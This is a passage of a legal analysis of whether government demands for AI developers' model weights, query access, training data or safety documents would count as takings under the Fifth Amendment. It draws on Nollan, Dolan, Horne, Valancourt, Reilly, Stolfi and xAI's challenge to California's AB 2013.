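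The government does not owe compensation for enforcing limits that have always applied to property owners. One such limit is nuisance law, which forbids people to use their property in ways that seriously harm the public or their neighbors. An order to stop a nuisance is not a taking because the owner never had a right to maintain one.

The Federal Circuit applied a similar idea in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988). Private companies had spent more than $200 million on a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant, but the government kept it from operating for fear of spreading nuclear weapons. The court held that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public. A judge might apply the same reasoning to an order blocking the release of a model that gave real help with building a weapon.

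A demand for the weights is harder to justify this way, because giving an agency a copy does not make the developer's copy any safer. The government would have to show that it needed the weights to control the danger, perhaps to learn how to detect or disable the harmful ability. Courts sometimes let the government keep property that someone has misused. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed the state to confiscate a car in which a man had met a prostitute, even though his wife co-owned it and had done nothing wrong. But that case followed an actual offense, whereas a model that evaluators have only tested may not have harmed anyone.

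Necessity is a separate exception. The common law let people enter someone else's property to avert an imminent public disaster, and the Court listed this privilege in *Cedar Point* among the traditional limits on ownership. The Court applied a related wartime rule in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) and held that the government owed nothing for oil facilities the Army had destroyed in Manila as Japanese forces approached.

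Two Supreme Court cases about government actions during the Second World War suggest that the government can't avoid paying for weights simply by showing that national security makes them useful. In one, the government took possession of coal mines to prevent strikes from interrupting production, and the Court required it to pay. In the other, the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent work. The Court found no taking there because the government had only restricted the use of the mines, without taking possession of them.

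Evidence about a particular model could change the answer. If evaluators found that criminals were using an unreleased model to shut down hospital networks, and engineers needed the weights that night to stop the attack, a court might well accept necessity as a defense for an emergency copy. The emergency would not justify keeping that copy for years afterward. A court would be much less likely to accept the defense for a law like Warner's July bill, which would require access to every frontier model before sale. The agency would be asking for the weights to find out whether there was a danger, so it could hardly show in advance that a disaster was imminent.

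Musser suggests that governments might extend the emergency exception, or the extra leeway states have traditionally had to protect public health, to some AI disclosure rules. His example is requiring frontier developers to share information about their safety testing, which is much easier to defend than demanding the model itself. Lower courts disagree about whether the government has a more general exemption when it acts under the police power, its broad authority to protect public health and safety. The Supreme Court recently declined to hear two cases on that question, according to Law360's *Justices Decline To Consider Police Raid Takings Circuit Split*, so the answer could depend on which court hears the developer's claim.

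## Can permission to release a model be traded for access?

Even if a demand for a developer's weights would be a taking by itself, the government can argue that the developer gave up the weights in exchange for permission to release the model. Courts accept this kind of exchange only if the permission is a benefit the government can grant, like parking in a city garage, rather than something the owner already has a right to do, like parking in her own driveway.

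In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court treated permission to sell a pesticide as a benefit, so EPA's conditions only had to be rationally related to a legitimate purpose. If releasing a model is instead an ordinary right, the government will need a stronger justification. This distinction matters only when a demand would otherwise be a taking, so it is most important for demands to transfer weights or allow on-site access. The government can probably demand documents and queries in confidence whether release is a benefit or a right.

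### Conditions on building permits

James and Marilyn Nollan wanted to replace a small beachfront bungalow in California with a three-bedroom house. The state's Coastal Commission would allow it only if they let the public walk along their beach, which lay between two public ones. The commission said the new house would add to a wall of buildings that hid the ocean and discouraged people from visiting it. The commission had put similar conditions on 43 of 60 permits in the area.

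In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the Nollans. The Court had no doubt that ordering them outright to open the beach would have been a taking. But it assumed that the commission could have refused them a permit in order to protect the public's view of the ocean. If so, the commission could also have granted the permit on a condition that protected the view, such as a height limit or even a public viewing spot on the Nollans' land. The commission instead required them to let people already on the beach walk past the house, which did not help people on the road see the ocean.

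The Court compared the condition to a law that bans shouting fire in a crowded theater but exempts anyone who pays the state $100. The ban has a good purpose, but the payment doesn't serve it. The Court called such a scheme "an out-and-out plan of extortion" when the condition lacks an "essential nexus," or close connection, to the reason for the ban.

Justice William Brennan, in dissent, thought the condition only had to be a rational way to pursue the state's goals. He also argued, citing *Monsanto*, that the commission had announced its policy in advance, so the Nollans could not reasonably expect to keep the public out. The majority answered in a footnote that Monsanto had been seeking a government benefit, whereas the right to build on one's own property "cannot remotely be described as a 'governmental benefit,'" even if the owner needs a permit. A developer would rely heavily on this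 footnote, because it suggests that Congress can't turn the release of a model into a benefit just by requiring a license.

The Court added a limit on the size of a demand in *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994). A demand must be roughly proportionate to the impact of the proposed development, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's summary of the case, *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (2026). An Oregon city would let Florence Dolan enlarge her store only if she gave up land for a public greenway along a creek and for a bicycle path. A bigger store could worsen the flooding and traffic the city wanted to reduce, so the demands were clearly connected to the expansion. But the city had not explained why flood control required a public greenway instead of a private one, or shown that the path would offset the extra traffic.

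These rules exist because officials who can refuse a valuable permit have a lot of power over the applicant. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2013) held that the test applies even if the applicant rejects the demand and the agency denies the permit, and that it also covers demands for money. By analogy, a developer that refused to hand over its weights and was denied permission to release the model might still be able to challenge the demand.

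The demands in *Nollan*, *Dolan* and *Koontz* came from officials deciding individual applications, whereas an AI access law would come from Congress. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a California county charged George Sheetz $23,420 for a permit to build a home, under a schedule of traffic fees that its elected board had adopted. The state courts did not apply the test because the fee came from legislation, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that exemption. It left open whether a condition that covers a whole class of properties must fit each one as closely as a condition an official sets for one owner. That question could matter a great deal for an AI access law, because Congress would be writing one rule for every frontier developer.

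### Raisins and inspections

In *Horne*, the government argued that raisin growers had agreed to hand over part of their crop in exchange for access to the market, but the Supreme Court disagreed. In a passage quoted in the Pacific Legal Foundation's *The right to use your property isn't a privilege*, the Court said that selling produce across state lines is not a special benefit that the government may "hold hostage." It acknowledged that the government could reasonably regulate those sales, but it distinguished *Monsanto*, reasoning that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous.

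Developers therefore have a strong argument under *Horne* that they don't have to give something up for the right to sell their own product. The government can also rely on *Horne*, by replying that a frontier model may be dangerous. The Court did not say how dangerous a product must be before permission to sell it counts as a benefit.

*Cedar Point* allows more demands for access. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules California farms can keep union organizers off private land* (2021), the Court found a taking partly because the organizers' visits were unrelated to any benefit the growers received or any danger to the public. This suggests that visits connected with a public risk might be different. OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* explains that the government may require access in exchange for a benefit if the condition has the necessary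 connection and rough proportionality.

Justice Stephen Breyer worried in dissent that the ruling would threaten ordinary inspections of food and preschools, according to Lewis & Clark Law School. The majority answered that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings when they are a condition of a permit, license or registration. Its examples included federal inspections of pesticides, drugs and nuclear material.

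That list is useful to the government because testing an AI model is more like an inspection than a demand for land for a bicycle path. Dolan's land would have offset harm that her store was likely to cause, while testing is meant to determine whether a product would cause harm. But inspectors normally leave a factory with at most a few samples, which is much less than a copy of a model's weights.

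### The publisher that got nothing in return

Valancourt Books publishes rare and out-of-print fiction from its founder's home in Richmond, Virginia, and prints copies as customers order them. In June 2018, the Copyright Office demanded a free copy of each of 341 Valancourt books for the Library of Congress. The penalty for refusing was up to $250 a book plus the retail price, and another $2,500 for willful or repeated refusal. Valancourt replied that it couldn't afford to send the books, which would cost more than $2,500, and offered to sell them to the government at cost. The office shortened the list to 240 books but would not withdraw its demand, so Valancourt sued.

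The program was much larger than this dispute. The office demanded 27,847 titles between fiscal year 2013 and early fiscal year 2019. The Institute for Justice, which represented Valancourt, put the value of the material the government collected in fiscal year 2021 alone at more than $44 million (*Appeals Court Strikes Down Federal Program*, 2023).

A trial judge ruled for the government, reasoning that Valancourt had given up the books in return for copyright protection. The D.C. Circuit reversed in *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Merrick B. Garland* (2023), an opinion by Chief Judge Srinivasan. It held that demanding physical books was a classic taking unless the publisher got something in exchange, and Valancourt got nothing. Authors receive copyright automatically when they write something down, and they keep it whether or not they send the government a copy. The government could not name any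 additional benefit to publishers for complying.

The demand was once part of a real exchange. The first copyright law, in 1790, required authors to deposit a copy to gain protection, and under a 1909 law they could lose their copyright if they ignored a demand for copies. Congress removed that penalty in 1976 but kept the fines. The government thought it strange that a law could become unconstitutional because Congress had made copyright easier to get. Srinivasan answered that Congress had ended the exchange when it separated the deposit from copyright protection, so the size of the burden did not matter. The court contrasted this with copyright registration, which also requires a deposit but gives the owner the right to sue infringers.

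The government also argued that Valancourt could avoid the demand by giving up its copyrights. The court said a "simple, seamless, and transparent" way to opt out might make the deposit voluntary, but it did not decide whether a known and costless option would be enough. No such option appeared in any statute, regulation or guidance. The government first mentioned it during the lawsuit, and the office's own manual described a $125 fee for recording that an owner had abandoned a copyright.

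The ruling covers only physical copies. During the lawsuit, the office offered to accept electronic files instead, but Valancourt refused, partly because it had probably lost some of them in a burglary. Neither side asked the appeals court to rule on files. In December, the full D.C. Circuit (2023) declined to rehear the case, and none of its judges asked for a vote.

If a court extended this reasoning to weights, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be vulnerable when applied to a model that the developer never released. A duty limited to released models could also fail, because the copyright deposit requirement applied only to published books. Valancourt could have avoided the demand by not publishing, yet the court did not treat publishing as a benefit that the government had given it in exchange for the copies. This weakens the case for Warner's July bill, because the NSA would have no permission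 to give in return for access.

Congress could fix the problem in the copyright law fairly easily. The Congressional Research Service's *D.C. Circuit Finds Mandatory Copyright Deposit Requirement an Unconstitutional Taking* (2023) suggests giving publishers that comply an extra benefit, such as more time to sue infringers. Congress could instead create a formal opt-out or pay for the books. An opt-out is harder to design for AI. If developers already have a right to release their models, a law that lets them avoid handing the models over by giving up that right has the same flaw as telling the Hornes to stop selling raisins.

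### When participation is voluntary

The government has done much better in recent cases about Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people and some younger people with disabilities. A 2022 law directs officials to negotiate lower prices for some of Medicare's most expensive drugs. A company that won't agree to a price owes a tax on the drug's sales that starts at about 186 percent of the sale price and rises to 1,900 percent. To avoid the tax without agreeing, the company must withdraw all its drugs from two Medicare and Medicaid programs (Medicaid covers people with low incomes).

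Bristol Myers Squibb and Janssen agreed to prices for the blood thinners Eliquis and Xarelto but sued, arguing that the law forced them to hand over their drugs for less than they were worth. In *Janssen Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. Sec'y of HHS* (2025), the Third Circuit ruled against them by two votes to one. The majority said that no taking had occurred because the companies could stop doing business with the government. They would lose a lot of revenue, but "economic hardship is not equivalent to legal compulsion." The majority distinguished *Horne* because the Hornes would have had to leave the raisin market, whereas the drug companies could still sell to private buyers.

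The companies also asked the court to apply the test from *Nollan* and *Dolan*. The majority refused, noting that the Supreme Court had applied it only to land-use permits. The majority added that the program would pass the test anyway, because lower prices served Medicare's purpose and the companies received payments for many other drugs in return.

Judge Thomas Hardiman's dissent accepted that the government can choose what to buy and what to pay, but objected to the tax, which he read as applying to private sales too. The statute required 11 to 23 months' notice to leave one of the Medicare programs, so to escape the tax when it began in October 2023, the companies would have had to give notice by January 29, 2022, months before the law existed. Janssen estimated that the tax on Xarelto alone would probably exceed $90 billion in the first year. Medicare officials had promised to let companies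 leave in 30 days, but Hardiman, unlike the majority, did not think the officials could lawfully do so.

Hardiman's argument about timing is persuasive if he is right that officials had no power to shorten the notice period. But other judges have not agreed that the program was a taking, and IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Denies Cert to Pharma Industry Challenges to IRA's Negotiation Program* (2026) reported that only one circuit judge had written that it was. On May 18, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear appeals from six companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drug Companies Spurned by Supreme Court on Price Negotiation Law* (2026).

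The Court declined to hear whether the program makes companies give up constitutional rights in order to participate in Medicare, one of the questions listed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Boehringer Ingelheim Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. HHS*. Bullock (2026) points out in *From Constitutional Attack to Statutory Combat* that the denials did not settle the constitutional claims, but make it much less likely that such claims will bring down the program. The newer lawsuits mostly dispute how officials applied the statute to particular drugs.

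These rulings would help the government most if Congress required access only from developers that sell models to federal agencies. A developer that refused would lose its government customers but keep its private ones. A ban on releasing the model would close the private market too, and the Third Circuit used that difference to distinguish *Horne*. Timing would also matter, because even the majority relied on the companies' ability to leave before the tax began. The Hawley–Blumenthal duty starts when a developer takes steps to train a commercial model, so the developer could avoid it only by not building the model.

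### Are frontier models more like pesticides or raisins?

The comparison with pesticides is strongest for models that can help someone carry out a serious attack. Such a model could harm people who never bought or used it, much as a chemical can drift onto a neighbor's land. The government would argue that if Congress can forbid the sale of such a model, permission to sell it is a real benefit.

In *Monsanto*, the Court treated a federal pesticide license as a benefit even though companies had once sold pesticides without one. A developer would point out that it can release a model today without permission, but if the absence of a licensing system settled the matter, Congress could hardly ever create a new one for a dangerous product.

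Developers can respond that most people use AI models for ordinary work, such as writing software or drafting letters. A large model may turn out to be harmless, unlike a pesticide, which is poisonous by design. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers models based on how much computing was used to train them, so it could apply to one that nobody has shown to be dangerous. Releasing such a model is easier to compare to building a house or selling raisins. Warner's July bill fits the pesticide comparison better because it covers models that do or could perform well at tasks that pose serious risks.

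Developers might also object that the government is reasoning in a circle if it demands weights to find out whether a model is dangerous enough to justify the demand. This objection seems weak because the EPA also requires studies before it knows whether a pesticide is safe. The government only needs a good reason to suspect danger before testing, and a model's results on simpler tests could provide one. A court would therefore probably accept the pesticide comparison for the most capable models, if the law identified them by what they can do. The comparison would be harder to defend for a weaker model that the law covered only because of its size.

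Even if a court decided that releasing a model is an ordinary right, the government could still win. Building a house is an ordinary right too, but a state may attach a condition to a building permit if the condition meets the *Nollan* and *Dolan* test. The drug companies wanted the Third Circuit to apply that test because they thought it would help them, but a developer facing a demand for its weights might want to avoid it. If the test did not apply, release was not a government benefit, and the demand counted as a physical appropriation, *Horne* would require compensation regardless of the government's reasons. The government could cite *Cedar Point* to argue that the test also covers safety inspections outside land use.

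### Applying the test to three demands

Suppose Congress bans the release of any frontier model until federal evaluators have tested whether it helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The ban is meant to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. A condition on release must serve that purpose, and its burden must be roughly proportionate to the risk the release creates.

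Query access should pass easily. Evaluators could ask the model to break into a test network or plan a dangerous experiment, and the answers would show whether it has the abilities Congress is worried about. The developer keeps its weights and mostly gives up some computing and staff time. Evaluators could also justify asking for a version with its safeguards switched off, because users sometimes find ways around them. The demand would become harder to defend if the agency wanted unlimited free use, or used its access to study the model's political opinions, which have nothing to do with a ban aimed at cyberattacks and biological weapons.

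Requiring a developer to hand over its weights for the same tests has the same connection to the ban, so the dispute would be about proportionality. A developer would cite *Dolan* and ask why evaluators need their own copy when they could send queries or visit. The city in *Dolan* lost partly because it couldn't explain why it needed a public greenway when a private one would also have left room for floodwater. The agency would similarly have to explain why it needs a copy. It might say that its test questions are classified and can't leave a government network, or that it has to train the model further without the developer watching.

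The government could reply that *Dolan* requires only that a condition be roughly proportionate to the harm, not that it be the least burdensome method, and that a biological attack could kill a great many people. That is a serious argument, but it depends on evidence that the model could contribute to such an attack. If a law demanded every frontier model's weights without first finding what each model can do, its validity would depend on how courts answer the question that *Sheetz* left open. The demand would be much more likely to be upheld if it applied only after queries had revealed a worrying ability, and if the agency had to delete its copy after testing. An agency that kept the weights indefinitely would have trouble justifying this as part of a test it had already finished.

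A demand for the full training data would probably fail. The data has some connection to the ban, because evaluators could use it to check whether the model learned from detailed papers on dangerous viruses. They might also want to check whether it contains their test questions, since a model trained on the answers could appear more capable than it is. But the data also includes a huge amount of material unrelated to weapons, such as novels and recipes. Evaluators could learn most of what they need by searching the data on the developer's computers or requesting the parts about biology and computer security.

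Congress might want the full data for other reasons, such as finding out whether a developer copied books without permission. Those reasons would not justify the condition if Congress had justified the ban only by the danger of attacks. Like the path across the Nollans' beach, the data might serve a worthwhile public purpose, but not the one that justified withholding permission.

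## Does it matter whether the secret goes to evaluators or to the public?

If a law requires a developer to hand over its training recipe, government evaluators could review it confidentially, or an agency could publish it for competitors to copy. The difference should matter a great deal, because in *Monsanto* the Supreme Court treated competitors' gain as the source of the harm. Most court decisions since then concern publication, and not all of them favor the company. Courts have said much less about secrets that stay with government evaluators.

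### Cigarette recipes

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state's health department a list of the ingredients they added to each brand, in descending order of quantity. The department could publish a list if it had a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that publication could reduce risks to public health. The companies considered their flavoring mixtures valuable secrets. They already sent ingredient lists to the federal government, but those lists did not name brands, and officials had to keep them confidential.

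In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit ruled for the companies, though the judges did not agree on why. Judge Juan Torruella used the *Penn Central* test. He reasoned that the companies had invested in their recipes while the law protected them, that publication would destroy the recipes' value, and that Massachusetts had shown too little benefit to public health. The law let officials publish the whole list without finding that any ingredient was harmful. He also refused to treat permission to sell cigarettes in Massachusetts as a benefit given in exchange for the recipes.

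Judge Bruce Selya agreed with the result but thought the court did not need to weigh these factors. He considered publication a per se taking because a recipe is no longer a secret once the state publishes it. Judge Kermit Lipez dissented and would have upheld the law. A developer could cite Selya's opinion but could not claim that the First Circuit had adopted the per se rule for trade secrets.

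*Reilly* would be most useful against a law that let officials publish a developer's weights or detailed training methods, and much less useful against confidential testing, because Torruella objected to the loss of secrecy. The decision also suggests that Congress should publish no more than the public needs. For example, an agency could warn people that a model gives dangerous help with making a virus, without revealing how the developer trained it.

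### Drug prices in Oregon

Oregon took a more cautious approach in a 2018 law on drug prices. If a month's supply of a drug costs at least $100 and the price rises by 10 percent or more in a year, the manufacturer must explain the increase to a state agency. It must also report its costs, revenue and profit for that drug. The agency posts the reports online but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By the end of 2023, companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and the agency had not published any of them.

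PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, sued anyway. A trial judge agreed that the state could not publish any trade secret under the law without paying for it. The Ninth Circuit reversed in August 2025. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, Koh (2025) relied heavily on the fact that PhRMA had challenged the whole law before officials had published anything. PhRMA therefore had to show that every possible disclosure would be a taking.

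PhRMA could not show this, because disclosures could differ so much. Some trade secrets are compilations, and the agency might publish part of one without destroying most of its value. The public interest might also be much stronger in some cases than in others. Koh accepted that publishing a secret that consisted of a single figure might destroy it entirely, so a company could still bring a claim over a particular disclosure.

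Koh also doubted that drug companies could reasonably expect complete secrecy. Governments have regulated medicines for more than a century, and Oregon's trade secret law has had a public-interest exception since 1987. The companies knew about the risk of publication when they submitted their reports, much as Monsanto did after 1978, and they could avoid that risk by not selling in Oregon. The trial judge had found no exchange, but Koh held that the companies received access to a highly regulated market and were in a position closer to Monsanto's than to the raisin growers' in *Horne*.

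This is hard to reconcile with Torruella's view that permission to sell cigarettes was not a benefit. An AI developer would prefer Torruella's view, and could add that Koh's reasoning depended partly on governments' long history of regulating medicines, while Congress has no comparable history with AI models. But Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on the free-speech part of the case, agreed that the takings claim failed because of Oregon's long-standing public-interest exception. A clear exception in an AI law would weaken claims over models that developers trained after the law passed, even without a century of regulation.

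The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in October 2025, and PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to review it the following February, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026). The case's name changed because Oregon's agency had a new director. On June 22, 2026, the Court asked the federal government for its view on whether the Court should take the case. Morgan (2026) notes in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that the Court makes only about a dozen such requests each term. The request therefore suggests interest but does not guarantee review.

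PhRMA wants the Court to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries "categorically lack" reasonable expectations about their trade secrets, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026). PhRMA's question exaggerates the ruling, since Koh wrote that expectations would vary with the secret and the reason for disclosing it. PhRMA also argues in its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) that the ruling conflicts with decisions of other appeals courts.

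xAI supported PhRMA's request. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) warns that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning endangers any company's secrets, including AI training data and Coca-Cola's formula. The warning seems overstated for a company outside a heavily regulated industry, but xAI had an obvious reason to give it. Three weeks earlier, a trial judge in the same circuit had ruled against it in its own case.

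### xAI's challenge to California

AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, took effect on January 1, 2026, for developers of generative AI systems available to Californians. A summary must cover at least 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. The law exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defense, but has no exemption for trade secrets.

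The law also does not specify how detailed a high-level summary must be, and it has no penalties of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expected the state attorney general to enforce it through California's general law on unfair competition. He added that xAI's case would be much weaker if the attorney general accepted the general summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted.

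xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and posted a short summary of its own the next day. It said this revealed no trade secrets but feared that the law required more. In January it asked the court to block enforcement while the case continued. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) explains that developers look for good data that their competitors are not using, because unusual data can give a model unusual abilities. The company argued that consumers care about how a model performs, not the technical details of its training data, so the main beneficiaries of the law would be its rivals.

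xAI made two takings arguments in its motion. It cited *Cedar Point* to argue that forcing it to publish its secrets was a per se taking, and *Reilly* to argue that the law was a regulatory taking under *Penn Central*. xAI said it had expected its secrets to stay protected and, as Hattingh notes, that it had learned of the new rules only a full calendar year after it began operating.

Unlike PhRMA, xAI challenged the law only as it applied to its own secrets. It therefore had to show what it would itself lose, but not that every developer's summary would be a taking.

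On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He held that xAI could sue, because it had posted only a limited summary and California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But he found that xAI had not identified its trade secrets clearly enough. According to PPC Land (2026), xAI had argued that differences between developers' datasets matter to competition, but had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its methods of cleaning them were distinctive. The judge criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

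Because xAI had not shown that any trade secret was at stake, the ruling gives little guidance on when publishing one would be a taking. The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, so xAI could try again with better evidence. It would have to describe its secrets in enough detail to prove they exist without making them public. Courts regularly let companies file sensitive evidence under seal for this reason.

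The judge also rejected xAI's other arguments at this stage. He treated the required summaries as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political speech. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not the likelihood of success needed for an injunction. Its claim that the law was too vague also failed, partly because xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint.

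xAI appealed. In July, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, filed a brief supporting California with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. They compare the summary to an ingredient label and point out that AB 2013 does not require developers to release their datasets, algorithms or source code. They add that xAI's own lawyer had compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. The comparison helps California with the general summary, but a precise recipe would be closer to what the tobacco companies were protecting in *Reilly*.

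The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes how another brief supporting California argues that courts should be lenient toward laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. The two sides were still exchanging briefs when these groups filed theirs, and the Ninth Circuit took more than six months after argument to decide *Stolfi*, so its ruling on AB 2013 may not come until well into 2027.

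### Why the xAI case may say little about testing

Even a clear victory for xAI would not establish that confidential testing is a taking. The company's strongest complaint is that AB 2013 would let its rivals see how it trains its models. If CAISI's staff examined the same information and kept it secret, the rivals would learn nothing. Hattingh suggests that giving the information to regulators might meet some of the public's need for it. If a court struck down AB 2013 for that reason, the government could cite the decision to defend confidential testing.

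A victory for California would also leave open whether the Constitution allows the government to demand a developer's weights. xAI lost in the trial court because it had not shown that a general summary would reveal a secret. A developer ordered to hand over closed weights would not have that problem, because the weights are almost certainly a trade secret. The court would then have to consider the questions that Judge Bernal did not reach, such as whether the government's copy was a physical appropriation, and the risks of storing that copy, which a summary on a website does not create.

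The appeal could still affect a later case about weights if the Ninth Circuit discusses what AI developers could reasonably expect or whether the right to offer a model in California is a benefit.

An older case about drug benefits is closer to confidential testing. Pharmacy benefit managers are middlemen that negotiate drug prices for insurers and employers. A 2003 Maine law required them to tell these clients about conflicts of interest and their financial dealings with drug manufacturers. The managers said the terms of these deals were trade secrets, but they could mark information as confidential, and the client then generally could not pass it on.

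The First Circuit upheld the law in *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe* (2005). Torruella, who had written the lead opinion in *Reilly*, saw an important difference between telling clients who had to keep the secret and telling the public. The other two judges wrote the controlling opinion on the takings claim. Koh cites their opinion for the point that the managers should have expected possible disclosure because the government heavily regulates healthcare.

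The government can make a good argument by analogy to *Rowe*. Maine's law required managers to give the information to clients, who could use it to demand a better price. That could cost the managers money even if the clients told nobody else. A government evaluator who only tests a model for safety has no similar reason to use a secret against its owner. The analogy is weaker if the agency also buys AI services, and weaker still for model weights, because Maine did not demand a working copy of a product.

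### The laws that protect submitted secrets

The most general protection against the government publishing secrets it receives in confidence is the Trade Secrets Act, the criminal law that failed to protect Monsanto's early data. A federal employee who breaks it can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. But another statute, or a regulation that Congress has authorized, can permit a disclosure.

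The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, including records that companies have submitted. Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from someone outside the federal government. For decades, when a company had been required to submit information, many courts protected it only if its release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in the future.

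The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments. Grocers kept these figures private, and the government had promised not to reveal them. The Court held that these two facts were enough to make the figures confidential, whether or not their release would cause substantial harm. It did not decide whether information would still be confidential without such a promise.

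*Argus Leader* makes it fairly easy for a developer to keep its submissions from the public, as long as it guards the information as it normally would and gets a promise of confidentiality before submitting it. Exemption 4 can cover information that is not a trade secret if it is commercial and confidential, so an embarrassing test result might stay secret under the exemption even if the Takings Clause did not protect it. That may reassure developers, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether an agency has responded properly to a dangerous result.

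Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act usually prohibits the agency from releasing that information, because courts have read the Act to cover at least as much as the exemption does. Together, they generally prevent an agency from releasing a developer's secrets just because a journalist or competitor asks for them.

Exemption 4 covers information that an agency obtains from a company, so results from the government's own tests are harder to protect. If CAISI finds that a model can plan a cyberattack, the developer may not be able to use the exemption to keep that finding secret. The exemption should still cover parts of the report that reproduce the developer's information, such as details of the model's design. Other exemptions could apply to classified findings.

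Outside evaluators need separate rules, because the Trade Secrets Act mainly covers federal employees. Agencies usually use contracts to bar evaluators from disclosing the information or using it for other work. The pesticide and chemical laws add criminal penalties for contractors who leak. An AI law could do the same and also require contractors to record who opened a file, work on approved computers and delete their copies when they finish.

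### How a secret could still escape

None of these rules can restore secrecy after a leak, and the developer may have trouble getting compensation, since a theft is not an official decision to take its property. This is one reason to prefer on-site access over transferring the weights when evaluators could answer the same questions either way.

The government may also lawfully share a secret with people the developer did not expect. An agency with the power to share information might send it to a second agency that wants it for another purpose. A promise by CAISI would offer less protection if the second agency did not have to follow it. Under Warner's July bill, the NSA would open its test-bed to other federal agencies and some private companies. Congress could reduce the risk by applying the same restrictions to everyone who holds a copy.

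The secret could also reach Congress. The Freedom of Information Act does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, and a committee investigating an AI accident might demand the developer's files. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits and prosecution for what they say in debate, so a member could destroy a secret by reading it aloud in a hearing and not be personally liable. Committees often agree to view sensitive material privately, but this has to be negotiated.

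Private evaluators create a less obvious problem, because they may also work for a developer's competitors. Suppose an engineer spends March examining one developer's unusually cheap training method and then advises a competitor in April. Even if she tries to keep the secret, she can't forget it, and it could influence her advice. This would be very hard to prove, because the competitor might have had the same idea independently.

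The FRONTIER Act would let developers forbid auditors to copy documents or take notes, but auditors could still remember much of what they saw. Barring evaluators from working for competing developers for a year or two would protect developers better, but it could leave the government short of evaluators, since relatively few people have the necessary skills and many of them want to work in the industry.

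Congress may change the rules after the developer has submitted its information. Under *Monsanto*, an explicit guarantee in the AI statute would give the developer a much better claim for compensation than the general Trade Secrets Act would. A developer should therefore want that statute to specify who may see its secrets, how they may use them and when they must delete them.

The voluntary testing agreements offer less certain protection. In *Tri-Bio*, the Third Circuit treated a formal agency regulation as a promise a company could rely on. A developer could argue that CAISI's written promise should have the same effect, or it could sue for breach of contract if the agreement was binding. The government might respond that an agency cannot promise to keep a secret that Congress later orders it to reveal.

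### What state laws let developers redact

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, treats secrecy differently from AB 2013. It requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but they may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

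California also leaves trade secrets out of the public reports it prepares from developers' submissions. Sokhansanj calls these provisions a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of takings claims, but acknowledges that they may make the law less informative. The state does not automatically receive the passages that developers redact from their published plans, but the federal FRONTIER Act would require developers to send an unredacted copy to the Commerce Department.

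New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also allows developers to keep trade secrets out of their published safety documents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have let state officials see almost everything that developers hid from the public. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. The difference matters because officials who can't see the full text have to trust the developer's explanation and can't check whether a redacted passage really contains a secret.

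Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. An auditor can hardly check a safety plan if the developer has redacted the important parts, so the auditor's duty of confidentiality will matter at least as much as the developer's right to redact. The problem of auditors who also work for competitors will be especially relevant to these audits.

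Hattingh thinks the trade-secret exemptions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act make those laws easier to defend than AB 2013 but also create new problems. One involves developers' investment-backed expectations. If trade secrets are exempt for years, developers will plan their businesses around the exemption, and a legislature that later wants the information may face a stronger takings claim. He therefore sees the early years of AI regulation as an opportunity to set reasonable expectations before companies rely on complete secrecy.

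This concern is most convincing for secrets that a developer submitted under an explicit promise, as Monsanto did between 1972 and 1978. It is less convincing for passages that a developer redacted and never gave to the state, because the right to leave something out of one report is not a promise that no later law will require it.

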